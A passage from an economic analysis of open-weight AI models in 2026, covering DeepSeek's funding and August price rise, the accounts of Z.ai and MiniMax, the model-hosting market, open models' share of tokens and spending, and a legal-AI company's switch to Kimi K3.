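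DeepSeek raised a second round of funding in the autumn. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the new investors hold 17.3 percent of the company, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised, but earlier reports put the amount at about 105.5 billion yuan, which is consistent with the size of the stake.

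DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan between January and July 2026. At that rate, the money from the two funding rounds would cover its losses for more than a century, but DeepSeek clearly intends to spend much faster. Liang told investors in September that raising revenue was still not a priority, and the company was using more than 70 percent of its computing power to train new models and less than 30 percent to serve existing ones.

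DeepSeek may already earn enough to cover its earlier level of spending. Its revenue for the seven months through July was 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. At a margin of 82.9 percent, this left 394 million yuan towards research and other costs of about 1.1 billion yuan. The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by September. If the margin held, that pace would bring in about $830 million a year before research and other costs, which had been about $280 million a year. Annualized revenue is weak evidence of a year's profit, though, and V4's successors will cost more than V4 did.

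DeepSeek's freedom from pressure to make a profit may not last either. The company has hired the broker CITIC Securities to prepare a share listing in Shanghai. Liang can be patient with his own 20 billion yuan, but dozens of outside investors now want a return too.

### The price rise of August 2026

DeepSeek launched a preview of V4-Pro on April 24, 2026, at $3.48 per million output tokens, with a temporary 75 percent discount. Codersera's *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Goes Permanent* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made the discounted price of 87 cents permanent in May. On August 13 DeepSeek (2026) released the finished version of V4-Pro and announced new prices from August 16, with off-peak rates at half the peak rates. 刘's *DeepSeek不再白菜价？* (2026) lists the new prices in yuan.

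| V4-Pro, yuan per million tokens | Before | Peak | Off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| New input | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Output | 6 | 27 | 13.5 |

The peak output price is $3.96. The price of cached input rose most, to 12 times its old level. This matters to people who run AI agents because an agent resends the same long history at every step.

Mozilla calls this the first rise in the list price of an open model and puts the increase in output prices at 2.3 to 4.6 times. Whether it was the first depends on what one counts, since DeepSeek had already raised the output price of its standard chat model from $1.10 to $1.68 in September 2025. The size of the increase depends on the starting price. Compared with the undiscounted price in April, V4-Pro's output became 14 percent more expensive at peak hours and 43 percent cheaper at other times. Even the peak price was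 less than a twelfth of the $50 that Anthropic charged for its Fable 5 model, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026).

DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", as translated in Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, so an American office working normal hours pays the off-peak rate. Demand had also jumped. TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026) reports that V4-Flash-0731, a smaller model released two weeks earlier, had become the fastest-growing model ever by token use.

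A shortage of computing power explains the price rise better than a need to cover serving costs, because the API already had a margin of 82.9 percent. But DeepSeek also more than doubled the off-peak price, which it didn't need to do if it only wanted to move work out of busy hours. Either it was short of chips at all hours, which is plausible when training takes most of them, or it also wanted more revenue. The timing, between two funding rounds and ahead of a share listing, suggests that revenue mattered more than Liang admitted.

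### Did customers move to other hosts?

Liang told investors that DeepSeek had lost no customers because of the price increase. He was raising money at the time, and no public data confirm or contradict him. Some developers complained to Liu that V4-Pro was no longer good value, but they may not have stopped using it.

The revenue figures don't settle whether DeepSeek sold fewer tokens after raising its prices. Annualized revenue rose from less than $500 million "a few months ago" to $1 billion, while customers' costs rose to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their old level. If revenue was just under $500 million immediately before the increase, DeepSeek must have sold 13 to 56 percent fewer tokens afterwards. If it was $300 million, sales could have fallen by 26 percent or grown by 45 percent. DeepSeek could also have kept its customers but lost some of their work to cheaper hosts. Its models led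 the routing service OpenRouter in August, but that count doesn't separate DeepSeek's own service from other hosts.

When the new V4-Pro appeared on August 12, it was available only through an API, so customers could not easily get it elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, could not confirm that DeepSeek would publish the weights, though he thought it likely. Other hosts did offer the April version and V4-Flash-0731. DeepSeek raised the price of its best model while no other host was competing to sell that exact model, much as a closed developer would.

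DeepSeek had less power over the price of its small model. The peak output price of V4-Flash rose from 28 cents to $1.32 in August. On September 10, less than four weeks later, DeepSeek launched its successor, V4.1-Flash, at prices about 60 percent lower. Output now cost about 53 cents at peak hours and 26 cents off-peak, with the off-peak price slightly below the original 28 cents. Cheaper serving may explain the cut, but so may competition, since Z.ai had released a small model two weeks earlier.

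### What DeepSeek lost and gained by publishing its design

By publishing its designs, DeepSeek mainly lost a head start. Its own report placed V4-Pro level on public tests of agent work with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which come from model families that had adopted DeepSeek's designs. By August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above V4-Pro among open models. Z.ai has also overtaken DeepSeek in sales, with annualized revenue of $1.8 billion, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*. Moonshot and Z.ai have capable researchers who might have found similar methods on their own, so the head start would probably have lasted months rather than years.

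In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving field, and that a company's lasting advantage is what its staff know. He also thought that publishing attracts good researchers, who take pride in seeing others build on their work. That is hard to test, because nobody knows whom DeepSeek would have hired if it hadn't published. Rivals can also use the published reports to find people to recruit. The phone maker Xiaomi hired Luo Fuli, who co-wrote DeepSeek's V2 report, to lead its own work on AI models.

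Openness brought DeepSeek many users, most of whom paid nothing. The company is now trying to move some of them to its own products. When it raised prices, it also released an open programming tool to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code (Constantin, 2026, *DeepSeek price increase lands with a Claude Code rival*).

DeepSeek's reputation has brought in far more money from investors than from customers. Its second funding round raised about 220 times as much as customers had paid in the first seven months of the year, and investor demand was so strong that DeepSeek roughly doubled its original target. Those investors were backing a company that had become famous by publishing how its models worked. A developer that published equally good designs today would not get the same attention, because DeepSeek has already done it.

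## Z.ai and MiniMax: what listed companies' accounts show

DeepSeek is private, and most of what outsiders know about its revenue and margins comes from press reports. Z.ai and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers of open-weight models, have to publish accounts because they listed in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026. Their latest results cover the six months to June 2026. KPMG and Ernst & Young reviewed them, which is a lighter check than a full audit.

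Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, makes the GLM family of language models, which customers use mainly for programming. MiniMax makes language and video models and runs consumer apps, such as the video generator Hailuo AI.

### The models and their licences

| Model | Released | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | MIT licence, free for any use |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | MIT licence, free for any use |
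| Z.ai GLM-5 | February 2026 | MIT licence, free for any use |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | MiniMax's own licence, free up to a revenue limit |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open weights that other companies could host |
| MiniMax H3 (video) | Summer 2026 | Open weights |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Open weights, but very large cloud companies need Z.ai's permission to sell access |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | MIT licence, free for any use |

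Both companies started with permissive licences and added conditions to their best models in 2026. MiniMax's M3 is free for commercial products that earn up to $20 million a year, according to 钛媒体's *免费的代价*, an article on how Chinese developers charge for open models abroad. Companies using M3 under these free terms must label their product "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify MiniMax once. Z.ai's condition affects far fewer companies. A cloud company with revenue above $10 billion needs a security review and a commercial licence before it can sell access to Z.ai's most advanced model (李, 2026, *智谱分析师交流会*).

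钛媒体 argues that Z.ai can afford to release GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence because it earns most of its money from its own API, and every free copy helps to advertise that service. Z.ai had already advertised the model by offering it free on two developer platforms in August, under the name Ox Alpha and without saying who had made it. Users ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days. At the 11 cents per million tokens that DeepSeek paid in 2025, serving them would have cost about $7 million, roughly a quarter of Z.ai's sales and marketing budget for the first half of the year. Z.ai then named itself as the developer, published the weights and set the price at a tenth of GLM-5.2's.

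The security review is much better suited to collecting money than to preventing misuse, because it covers only very large cloud companies, which are among the least likely to misuse the model. It may still have a safety purpose, since Z.ai's models are very good at finding flaws in software. The company reports a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of this skill, above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also sells the skill, and more than 100 security companies have built GLM into their products. Z.ai says it offers the most sensitive capabilities only to verified researchers, but it can enforce that rule only on its own API, not on downloaded copies.

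### Z.ai's move from private installation to API sales

The figures below come from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Million yuan, January to June | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 954 |
| API revenue | 29 | 825 |
| Private installation revenue | 162 | 129 |
| Gross profit | 95 | 252 |
| API gross margin | −0.4% | 24.6% |
| Private installation gross margin | 59.1% | 37.9% |
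| Overall gross margin | 50.0% | 26.4% |
| Research spending | 1,595 | 2,131 |
| Net loss | 2,358 | 2,072 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,752 | 1,964 |

In early 2025 Z.ai made money much as Mistral does, with 85 percent of revenue coming from installing models on customers' own computers. A year later total revenue was five times as high, and 86.5 percent of it came from the API and related subscriptions. *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, attributes the growth to programming. A chatbot usually answers in one step, whereas a programming tool reads files, changes them, runs the program and tries again, so a single job can use many times as many tokens.

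Sales from private installation were 20 percent lower than in the first half of 2025 and about 65 percent lower than in the second half, although part of the latter drop may be seasonal. Z.ai says it chose its projects more carefully and that some customers moved to the API. Open weights could also have reduced these sales, since a customer with capable engineers can install GLM without paying Z.ai, but the company does not say how many did so.

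The overall margin fell because the API, which has a lower margin than private installation, became most of the business. Private installation also became less profitable, partly because Z.ai sold more agent systems, which need expensive work for each customer. The overall margin would have fallen much further, to about 5 percent, if the API margin had not improved from −0.4 percent.

Z.ai attributes its better API margin to larger scale, higher prices and lower serving costs. By the end of August its average API price had risen by about 101 percent since the start of the year, and it says the cost of serving a token had fallen by 80 percent. If both changes applied to the same tokens, they would have lifted the API margin from 18.9 percent in 2025 to about 92 percent, far above the 24.6 percent that Z.ai reported. Some of the changes probably came too late to affect the first half, so the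 margin should be higher in the second half of 2026. Customers may also have moved to more expensive models, as 虎嗅网 points out, which would raise the average price without making each sale more profitable. The price and cost changes are therefore a poor guide to how much higher the margin will be.

### Why the net loss fell while the adjusted loss grew

Z.ai's net loss fell by 286 million yuan only because an accounting loss on its shares shrank. Before the listing, early investors had the right to make Z.ai buy back their shares. Accounting rules treat such shares as a debt, and the company records a loss whenever the debt grows, even though it pays no cash. This loss was 429 million yuan in the first half of 2025. The investors' right ended when Z.ai listed in January, so the loss was only 22 million yuan in the first half of 2026.

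The adjusted loss excludes this item, staff pay in shares and the cost of the listing. It grew by 212 million yuan, mainly because research spending rose by 537 million while gross profit rose by only 156 million. The adjusted loss still makes the business look slightly better than it was, because it includes 144 million yuan of profit from companies in which Z.ai owns a stake, up from 14 million a year earlier. Without such items, the operating loss grew by 247 million yuan, to 2.15 billion.

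The losses shrank quickly relative to sales. 虎嗅网 calculated that Z.ai's adjusted loss for each yuan of revenue fell from 9.2 yuan in the first half of 2025 to 2.1 yuan a year later.

### How much Z.ai would have to sell

The break-even rule for a single model treats its development as a one-off cost. Z.ai's research is closer to a running cost, because the company brought out six versions of its main model in about 11 months. To cover that research, gross profit has to match research spending in every period:

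revenue needed = research spending / gross margin = 2.13 billion yuan / 0.264 = 8.1 billion yuan per half-year.

Z.ai sold less than an eighth of that in the first half of 2026. Adding marketing and administration raises the requirement to 9.1 billion yuan.

Z.ai's sales have grown very quickly since June. 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reports that annualized revenue reached $1.6 billion (about 10.8 billion yuan) in August, up from $1 billion in early July. The August figure covers only the cloud platform. 李 puts the whole company's annualized revenue at $1.8 billion in the first half of September and reports that Z.ai had just raised its year-end target from $2.4 billion to $3 billion.

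| Pace of sales | Revenue per half-year | Gross profit at 26.4% | After research of 2.13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 (actual) | 0.95 billion yuan | 0.25 billion | −1.9 billion |
| August ($1.6 billion annualized) | 5.4 billion | 1.4 billion | −0.7 billion |
| September ($1.8 billion) | 6.1 billion | 1.6 billion | −0.5 billion |
| Year-end target ($3 billion) | 10.1 billion | 2.7 billion | +0.5 billion |

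If Z.ai reaches its target and nothing else changes, it will cover its research, marketing and administration with a little to spare. The calculation assumes that sales stay at one month's pace for half a year, and that the margin and research spending stay at first-half levels. 李 also cautions that the $3 billion target measures annualized orders, which can differ from reported revenue.

At August's pace of revenue, a higher margin of 39.5 percent would cover Z.ai's research costs, but those costs will also rise. Z.ai raised about $5 billion in September and expects to spend about 30 billion yuan on computing, 40 percent of it for training and research. If it spreads that 12 billion yuan over three years, its half-yearly research costs will rise by 2 billion yuan, to almost double the present level. At a 26.4 percent margin, Z.ai would then need annualized revenue of about $4.6 billion to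 pay for research alone.

### MiniMax's apps and its API

MiniMax is smaller than Z.ai and further from breaking even. The table combines figures from MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Million dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.5 | 30.5 | 79.0 | 116.6 |
| Gross margin | −25% | 12% | 25% | 18% |
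| Adjusted net loss | 89 | 244 | 251 | 293 |

MiniMax's official net loss for 2025 was far larger, at $1.87 billion, mainly because the value of its early investors' shares rose before the listing.

Consumer products brought in most of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Subscribers to Hailuo AI, one of these products, pay for a finished app, so companies that host MiniMax's language models do not compete for those customers. In the first half of 2026, revenue from consumer products doubled to $42.6 million, while revenue from the API and other business services grew eightfold to $73.9 million, or 63 percent of the total.

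MiniMax's gross margin has fallen by almost half since the second half of 2025, from about 34 percent to 17.9 percent. The earlier figure comes from subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year. MiniMax compares its 17.9 percent with 12.1 percent a year earlier and presents it as an improvement. Since the second half of 2025, revenue has risen by 140 percent but gross profit by only 27 percent. The most likely cause is the shift to API sales, which also lowered Z.ai's overall margin, though MiniMax doesn't publish separate margins for its apps and its API.

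MiniMax spent $297 million on research in the half-year. At a gross margin of 17.9 percent, it would have needed about $1.66 billion in revenue to cover that, 14 times its actual revenue. Caixin put its annualized revenue at more than $800 million in August. At that rate and the same margin, six months would produce $400 million in revenue and about $71 million in gross profit, about a quarter of the half-year's research spending.

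MiniMax also earns money by adapting its open models for large customers. In September HUMAIN, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released an Arabic model that it had commissioned from MiniMax. The model is based on M3, with further training on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. Mistral sells the same kind of work to European companies. HUMAIN chose MiniMax even though M3's weights were already public.

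### How share sales pay for the losses

When a listed company issues new shares, it never has to repay the buyers' money, but each existing shareholder then owns a smaller part of the business. A company can cover losses this way for as long as investors expect large profits later.

Z.ai's listing raised HK$5.0 billion before costs, according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). By the end of June, the company had used 93 percent of what it received, and its bank loans had tripled since December to 2.2 billion yuan. In July it sold another 19.8 million shares for HK$31.4 billion, or 27.2 billion yuan, which would cover nearly seven years of adjusted losses at the first half's rate. The sale increased Z.ai's number of shares by only 4.4 percent.

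The July sale diluted existing shareholders so little because the share price had soared. Investors paid HK$116.20 per share at the listing and HK$1,588 in July. The price peaked at HK$2,980 in June and had fallen to HK$740 by September 17, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). To raise HK$10 billion, Z.ai would have to issue 86 million shares at the listing price, 6.3 million at the July price, or 13.5 million at the September price. If the price fell further, funding the same research budget by selling shares would dilute shareholders more.

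Part of the $5 billion that Z.ai raised in September came from convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price. MiniMax also issued convertible bonds in July, raising HK$6.5 billion, and sold new shares for HK$9.5 billion, which increased its share count by 11 percent. The bonds pay no interest and fall due in 2027, and holders can exchange them for shares at HK$335 each. If the share price is below that when the bonds fall due, the holders will want cash, and MiniMax will have to repay about $830 million. It could pay, since it had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June and received another $1.2 billion from the share sale, but the repayment would use up the equivalent of almost a year and a half of research spending at the present rate.

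### How much of the loss comes from openness?

Closed developers also spend more on research than they earn in revenue. The Information reported that OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $6.7 billion on research and development, or $1.56 for each dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai spent 2.2 yuan for each yuan of revenue, and MiniMax spent $2.55 for each dollar. The two Chinese companies spend more relative to revenue, but they are also much smaller, and developing a competitive model costs a small company almost as much as it costs a large one. Research spending above revenue therefore does not show that open release has failed.

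Openness is more likely to affect the gross margin, through price competition from other hosts. The Information also reported that Anthropic expected a gross margin of about 40 percent for 2025, well above Z.ai's and MiniMax's. At that margin, Z.ai would have covered its research costs at August's pace. But the difference could have other causes. Anthropic had far more revenue over which to spread its serving costs, and American export rules limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. 钛媒体 adds that a price war has made profits in China very thin, but that can't be the whole explanation, since MiniMax earns 61 percent of its revenue outside mainland China and has a lower margin than Z.ai. DeepSeek's reported API margin of 82.9 percent suggests that open release doesn't have to lead to a low margin.

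Open release has not held back Z.ai's growth either. 36氪's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026) calculates that Z.ai took five months to grow from $100 million to $1 billion in annualized revenue, while Anthropic took 15. Anthropic did so earlier, when fewer companies were buying AI for programming, so the comparison favours Z.ai.

Z.ai also doubled its average price while other companies were hosting its models, which should have been difficult if those hosts were competing hard on price. A shortage of computing power made this possible, because Z.ai didn't need to match the cheapest host while customers were queueing. After GLM-5 came out in February, Z.ai had so few chips that it limited its programming subscription to 500 new customers a day. When it fully reopened sales around the start of August, they rose to more than 15 times their earlier level.

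The same shortage sent most of the demand for GLM-5.2 to other companies. 李 reports that after the model's release in June, Z.ai could handle only about 10 percent of the traffic, and that hosts running the open weights served most of the rest. Z.ai could not have served those customers itself, so it did not lose the full value of the sales. A closed developer with the same shortage could have licensed the model to other companies for a fee.

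The fees Z.ai did not collect from hosts could have been large compared with its own gross profit. If hosts sold 9 yuan of GLM-5.2 use for every yuan Z.ai sold, a 10 percent fee on their sales would have brought in 0.90 yuan at almost no cost, while Z.ai kept about 0.25 yuan of gross profit from its own sale. The real amount would have been smaller, because many hosts charge less than the developer and some would have dropped a model they had to pay for.

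Z.ai has since signed agreements with several large Chinese and foreign cloud companies, which will host GLM models and share the revenue. It expected to record the first income from these agreements in October 2026. It has not disclosed the companies' names or its share of the revenue. Because this income has hardly any direct cost, 100 million yuan of it would add as much gross profit as about 400 million yuan of API sales.

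## The hosting market: who earns money from open models

When Z.ai could serve only about a tenth of the demand for GLM-5.2, other hosts sold most of the rest and owed Z.ai nothing. Hosting has become crowded. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to the model and host they choose. The number of companies supplying models through it rose from 78 to 131 in a year, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026).

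### Where a customer's payment goes

If a company builds a customer-service assistant on an open model and pays someone else to run the model, up to five businesses can share the payment.

| Business | What it supplies | How it earns money |
|---|---|---|
| Router, such as OpenRouter | One connection to many models and hosts | A small percentage of what customers spend |
| Host, such as Fireworks | A running model | A price per token, or a charge for chips that it keeps ready |
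| Chip owner, such as a cloud company | Chips, buildings and electricity | Rent |
| Chip maker, such as Nvidia | New chips | The sale price |
| Developer, such as Z.ai | The weights | Nothing, unless a licence or contract requires a fee |

Some companies fill several of these roles. Amazon owns chips and hosts models on them, and Alibaba also develops models.

The host takes more risk than the chip owner. Sean (2026) points out in *Who Sells AI Inference, Explained* that the chip owner's income comes from capacity that somebody has committed to rent. A host that has signed such a contract owes the rent even when no requests arrive, so idle time raises its cost per token. DeepSeek's serving cost of 11 cents per million tokens in 2025 would have been 22 cents if its chips had done half as much work, and about $1.10 if they had done a tenth as much.

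Routers take less risk and earn less per token. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates OpenRouter's annualized revenue at $140 million in July 2026. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* puts its volume at 250 trillion tokens a month, so OpenRouter earned just under 5 cents per million tokens. Its income per token had fallen by about 60 percent as customers moved to cheap open models, because it takes a percentage of the price. The payments company Stripe still bought OpenRouter in August for a reported $7.5 billion, about 54 times its estimated annualized revenue.

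### How specialist hosts compete

Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI specialize in running models for other companies. Anyone can download the same weights, so these hosts have to compete on price, speed, reliability and extra services.

Fireworks rents chips and sells access to them in three ways, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026). Customers can share chips and pay for what they use, have chips to themselves, or reserve capacity. Fireworks disclosed annualized revenue of $1 billion in July 2026 and said more than 95 percent of its tokens came from custom work. Much of this work is running open models that customers have fine-tuned.

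Custom work protects a host from price competition. Customers who use an unmodified open model can switch hosts for a slightly lower price, but those with their own version would first have to set it up again and repeat their tests of speed and accuracy.

Baseten also concentrates on companies' own models. TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models* reports that Baseten's recurring revenue had tripled since its previous funding round earlier in the year. Baseten also claimed net dollar retention above 400 percent, meaning existing customers were spending more than four times what they had a year before.

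Investors have quickly raised their valuations of these hosts. Baseten's June round valued it at $11 billion to $13 billion (Dina, 2026, *Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn for AI inference*), less than half its later valuation. Fireworks raised money in July at a valuation of $17.5 billion, or 17.5 times its annualized revenue, and by October it was seeking a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion.

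We can't tell from these valuations whether hosting is profitable, because the three companies are private and don't publish accounts that would let outsiders calculate their gross margins. Hosting margins may vary widely, judging by the developers' own API businesses, where they range from 24.6 percent at Z.ai to a reported 82.9 percent at DeepSeek. A host can survive on a lower margin than a developer because it has no large training bill to recover.

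A host can also do some of the safety monitoring that the developer gave up, since every request passes through the host's computers. But a customer refused by one host can try another or run the model privately. Hosts also hold customers' confidential information. In October, Fireworks disclosed that an intruder had used the company's internal credentials to access settings in a limited number of customers' test jobs.

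### Open models' share of use and spending

The best public figures come from routers. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs one called AI Gateway. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open models handled 56 percent of AI Gateway's tokens in August 2026 but only 14 percent of its spending. The table compares these figures with OpenRouter's and with Mozilla's estimate for AI use in general, which *2026 Ai開源模型逼近巨頭 獲利鴻溝卻難跨越* (張, 2026) discusses.

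| Figures | Open share of use | Open share of money | Average closed price per token, compared with open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73–78% | Just over 25% | About 7 to 10 times |
| Mozilla's estimate, 2026 | About 33% | About 4% | About 12 times |

Vercel's spending figure is an estimate. According to the method notes in its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, which ignores discounts and cheaper hosts. It also counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open developers. Leaving out Qwen, Llama and Mistral understates the open share.

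A few heavy users may account for much of open models' share. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran any open model in production in June. Open models handled 29 percent of the gateway's tokens that month.

OpenRouter's rankings, by contrast, exaggerate the popularity of open models in the wider market. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz points out that they exclude requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Companies that use only Claude have little need for a router, while those looking for a cheaper model have a good reason to use one. In August, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter were open, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek had also just overtaken Google, which had led in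 number of requests for 51 weeks.

Neither router's data includes subscriptions to apps such as ChatGPT, or models that companies run on their own computers. Subscriptions bring closed developers a lot of money, which may be one reason open models have a smaller share of revenue in Mozilla's broader estimate. Company spending records also suggest that open models are less common outside the routers. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense platform Ramp, as saying that business spending on open models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate.

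### Lower prices or easier work?

Open models earn less per token partly because they cost less than closed models of similar ability. The best open model costs 60 percent as much as the closed leader by Mozilla's figures, and 30 percent as much as Anthropic's Fable 5, which scores two points higher. If everyone used only these models, a closed token would cost 1.7 to 3.3 times as much as an open one. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculated an actual ratio of 7.8 from Vercel's August data. The remaining factor of 2.3 to 4.7 must come mainly from which models people choose and what they use them for.

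Very cheap models process many of the tokens that go to open models. In July, DeepSeek's V4 Flash handled nearly a fifth of all tokens on Vercel's gateway, or about half of the total for open models, at a sixteenth of the gateway's average price. Much of this work had previously gone to Google's inexpensive models, especially in personal assistants. Replacing one cheap model with another shifts little revenue, even when it involves many tokens.

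Open models earned more when companies used them for harder jobs. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, both designed for long agent tasks, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. They accounted for most of the growth in July, when the open share of spending rose from under 4 percent to 8.6 percent. Vercel concludes that buyers first decide how capable a model they need for a task, then choose by price among the models that qualify. Dhruv Amin, who co-founded an app-building company, told Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, that companies using the strongest models for routine work were buying far more capability than they needed.

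Even in programming, closed developers earn most of the money. DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens from coding agents on Vercel's gateway in July, while Anthropic received more than 80 percent of the spending. Some of those jobs were surely harder than others, but Vercel's categories are too broad to separate them.

Tokens are also an uneven measure of work. Agents send a lot of cached input, which is cheap. Compared with cached input on OpenRouter, new input costs nearly 8 times as much and output costs 28 times as much. Suppose an agent's tokens are 90 percent cached input, 9 percent new input and 1 percent output, while a person's chat is 70 percent new input and 30 percent output. At OpenRouter's average rates, the chat would cost about seven times as much per token, even on the same model. Open models have grown largely through agent use, so token counts probably exaggerate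 their share of the world's AI work.

### Why buyers still chose closed models

Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech used OpenRouter data to study why customers pay more for closed models. Nagle (2025) summarizes the work in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. At the time, closed models handled nearly 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, according to MIT Sloan. Open models cost 87 percent less to run. They reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance at release and soon narrowed the gap.

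Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which an open model was both cheaper and at least as good on the available measures. They estimated that switching to open models in those cases would cut average prices by more than 70 percent and would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the market in 2025. They suggested that switching costs, brand loyalty or poor information kept customers from moving, but did not establish how much each mattered.

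Customers have since moved much of their use to open models, whose share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 percent in late November 2026. Changing models through a router was already easy in 2025, so technical difficulty can't have been the main obstacle there. The shift more likely happened because open models improved, especially for agents. Spending has moved much less, and closed models still account for nearly three quarters of it. This is consistent with Tunguz (2025), who judged that closed developers can keep charging high prices for critical work.

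Some of those customers have good reasons to pay more, which a general test score doesn't capture. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 points on a test of professional work, which means judges would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63 percent of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41 percent. Closed developers also include security audits and compliance with American health-privacy rules as standard. A hospital may be right to pay more for these, so the $24.8 billion estimate probably includes some savings that customers were right to pass up.

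### What it costs to run free weights

A company that downloads a large model needs enough chips to hold it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That would fill about 18 H800s, the chip DeepSeek used for V3. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $315,000 a year even if no one used the model, and the company would need more chips to serve many users at once. 張 notes that with too few requests, idle equipment can cost more than paying for an API. A host avoids much of this waste by pooling requests from many customers.

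The company also needs people to choose, test and maintain the model. Developers in Mozilla's survey were less likely to put open models into production than closed ones. The gap was wider at big companies, where the survey's first edition found rates of 57 percent for open models and 73 percent for closed ones. Big companies can afford the chips, so Mozilla blames the gap on the tools for running open models.

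The obstacles developers named only partly support this explanation. Computing cost was the most common, but 22 percent named a lack of specialist support, and comparing models, adapting them and connecting them to existing systems each troubled 18 percent. Developers who had stopped using open models were more likely than those who had stayed to complain about operating the models, but no more likely to complain about cost or compliance.

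When people run a model on a laptop or an office computer, they don't need a hosting company, but other businesses still gain. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. Individual volunteers made about 65 percent of the changes in its first months but only about 30 percent by 2026. Companies and the project's core team made most of the rest, and more of the hardware work was for Nvidia's chips than for any other company's. Hugging Face took on the founding team in February 2026, and in September Nvidia bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion. Nvidia now owns the main site for downloading open models and employs the people who maintain a leading program for running them.

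### Harvey's switch to Kimi K3

Harvey sells AI agents to law firms, and in 2026 its bill for closed models grew faster than its revenue. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50 percent at the start of the year to minus 50 percent by June. Its direct costs for every $100 of revenue therefore rose from about $50 to about $150. Customers began using its agents much more after an update in March, and its token use rose twentyfold during the year.

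In August Harvey released its own model, which it made by further training Kimi K3. Harvey's gross margin then became positive again, which required cutting direct costs by more than a third relative to revenue. People familiar with the work credited both the new model and other changes in how Harvey used AI, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to K3. Harvey declined to comment on its finances.

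Gross margin also leaves out the cost of training the new model. A company in Harvey's position can apply the break-even rule to its own spending:

tokens needed = cost of adapting the model / saving per token.

If adapting and testing an open model costs $2 million and saves $2 per million tokens, the company has to run a trillion tokens through it to recover the money. A small firm may never use that many, but a company whose use has grown twentyfold could reach that total quickly. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that companies should consider open models once they have plenty of traffic and data from their users.

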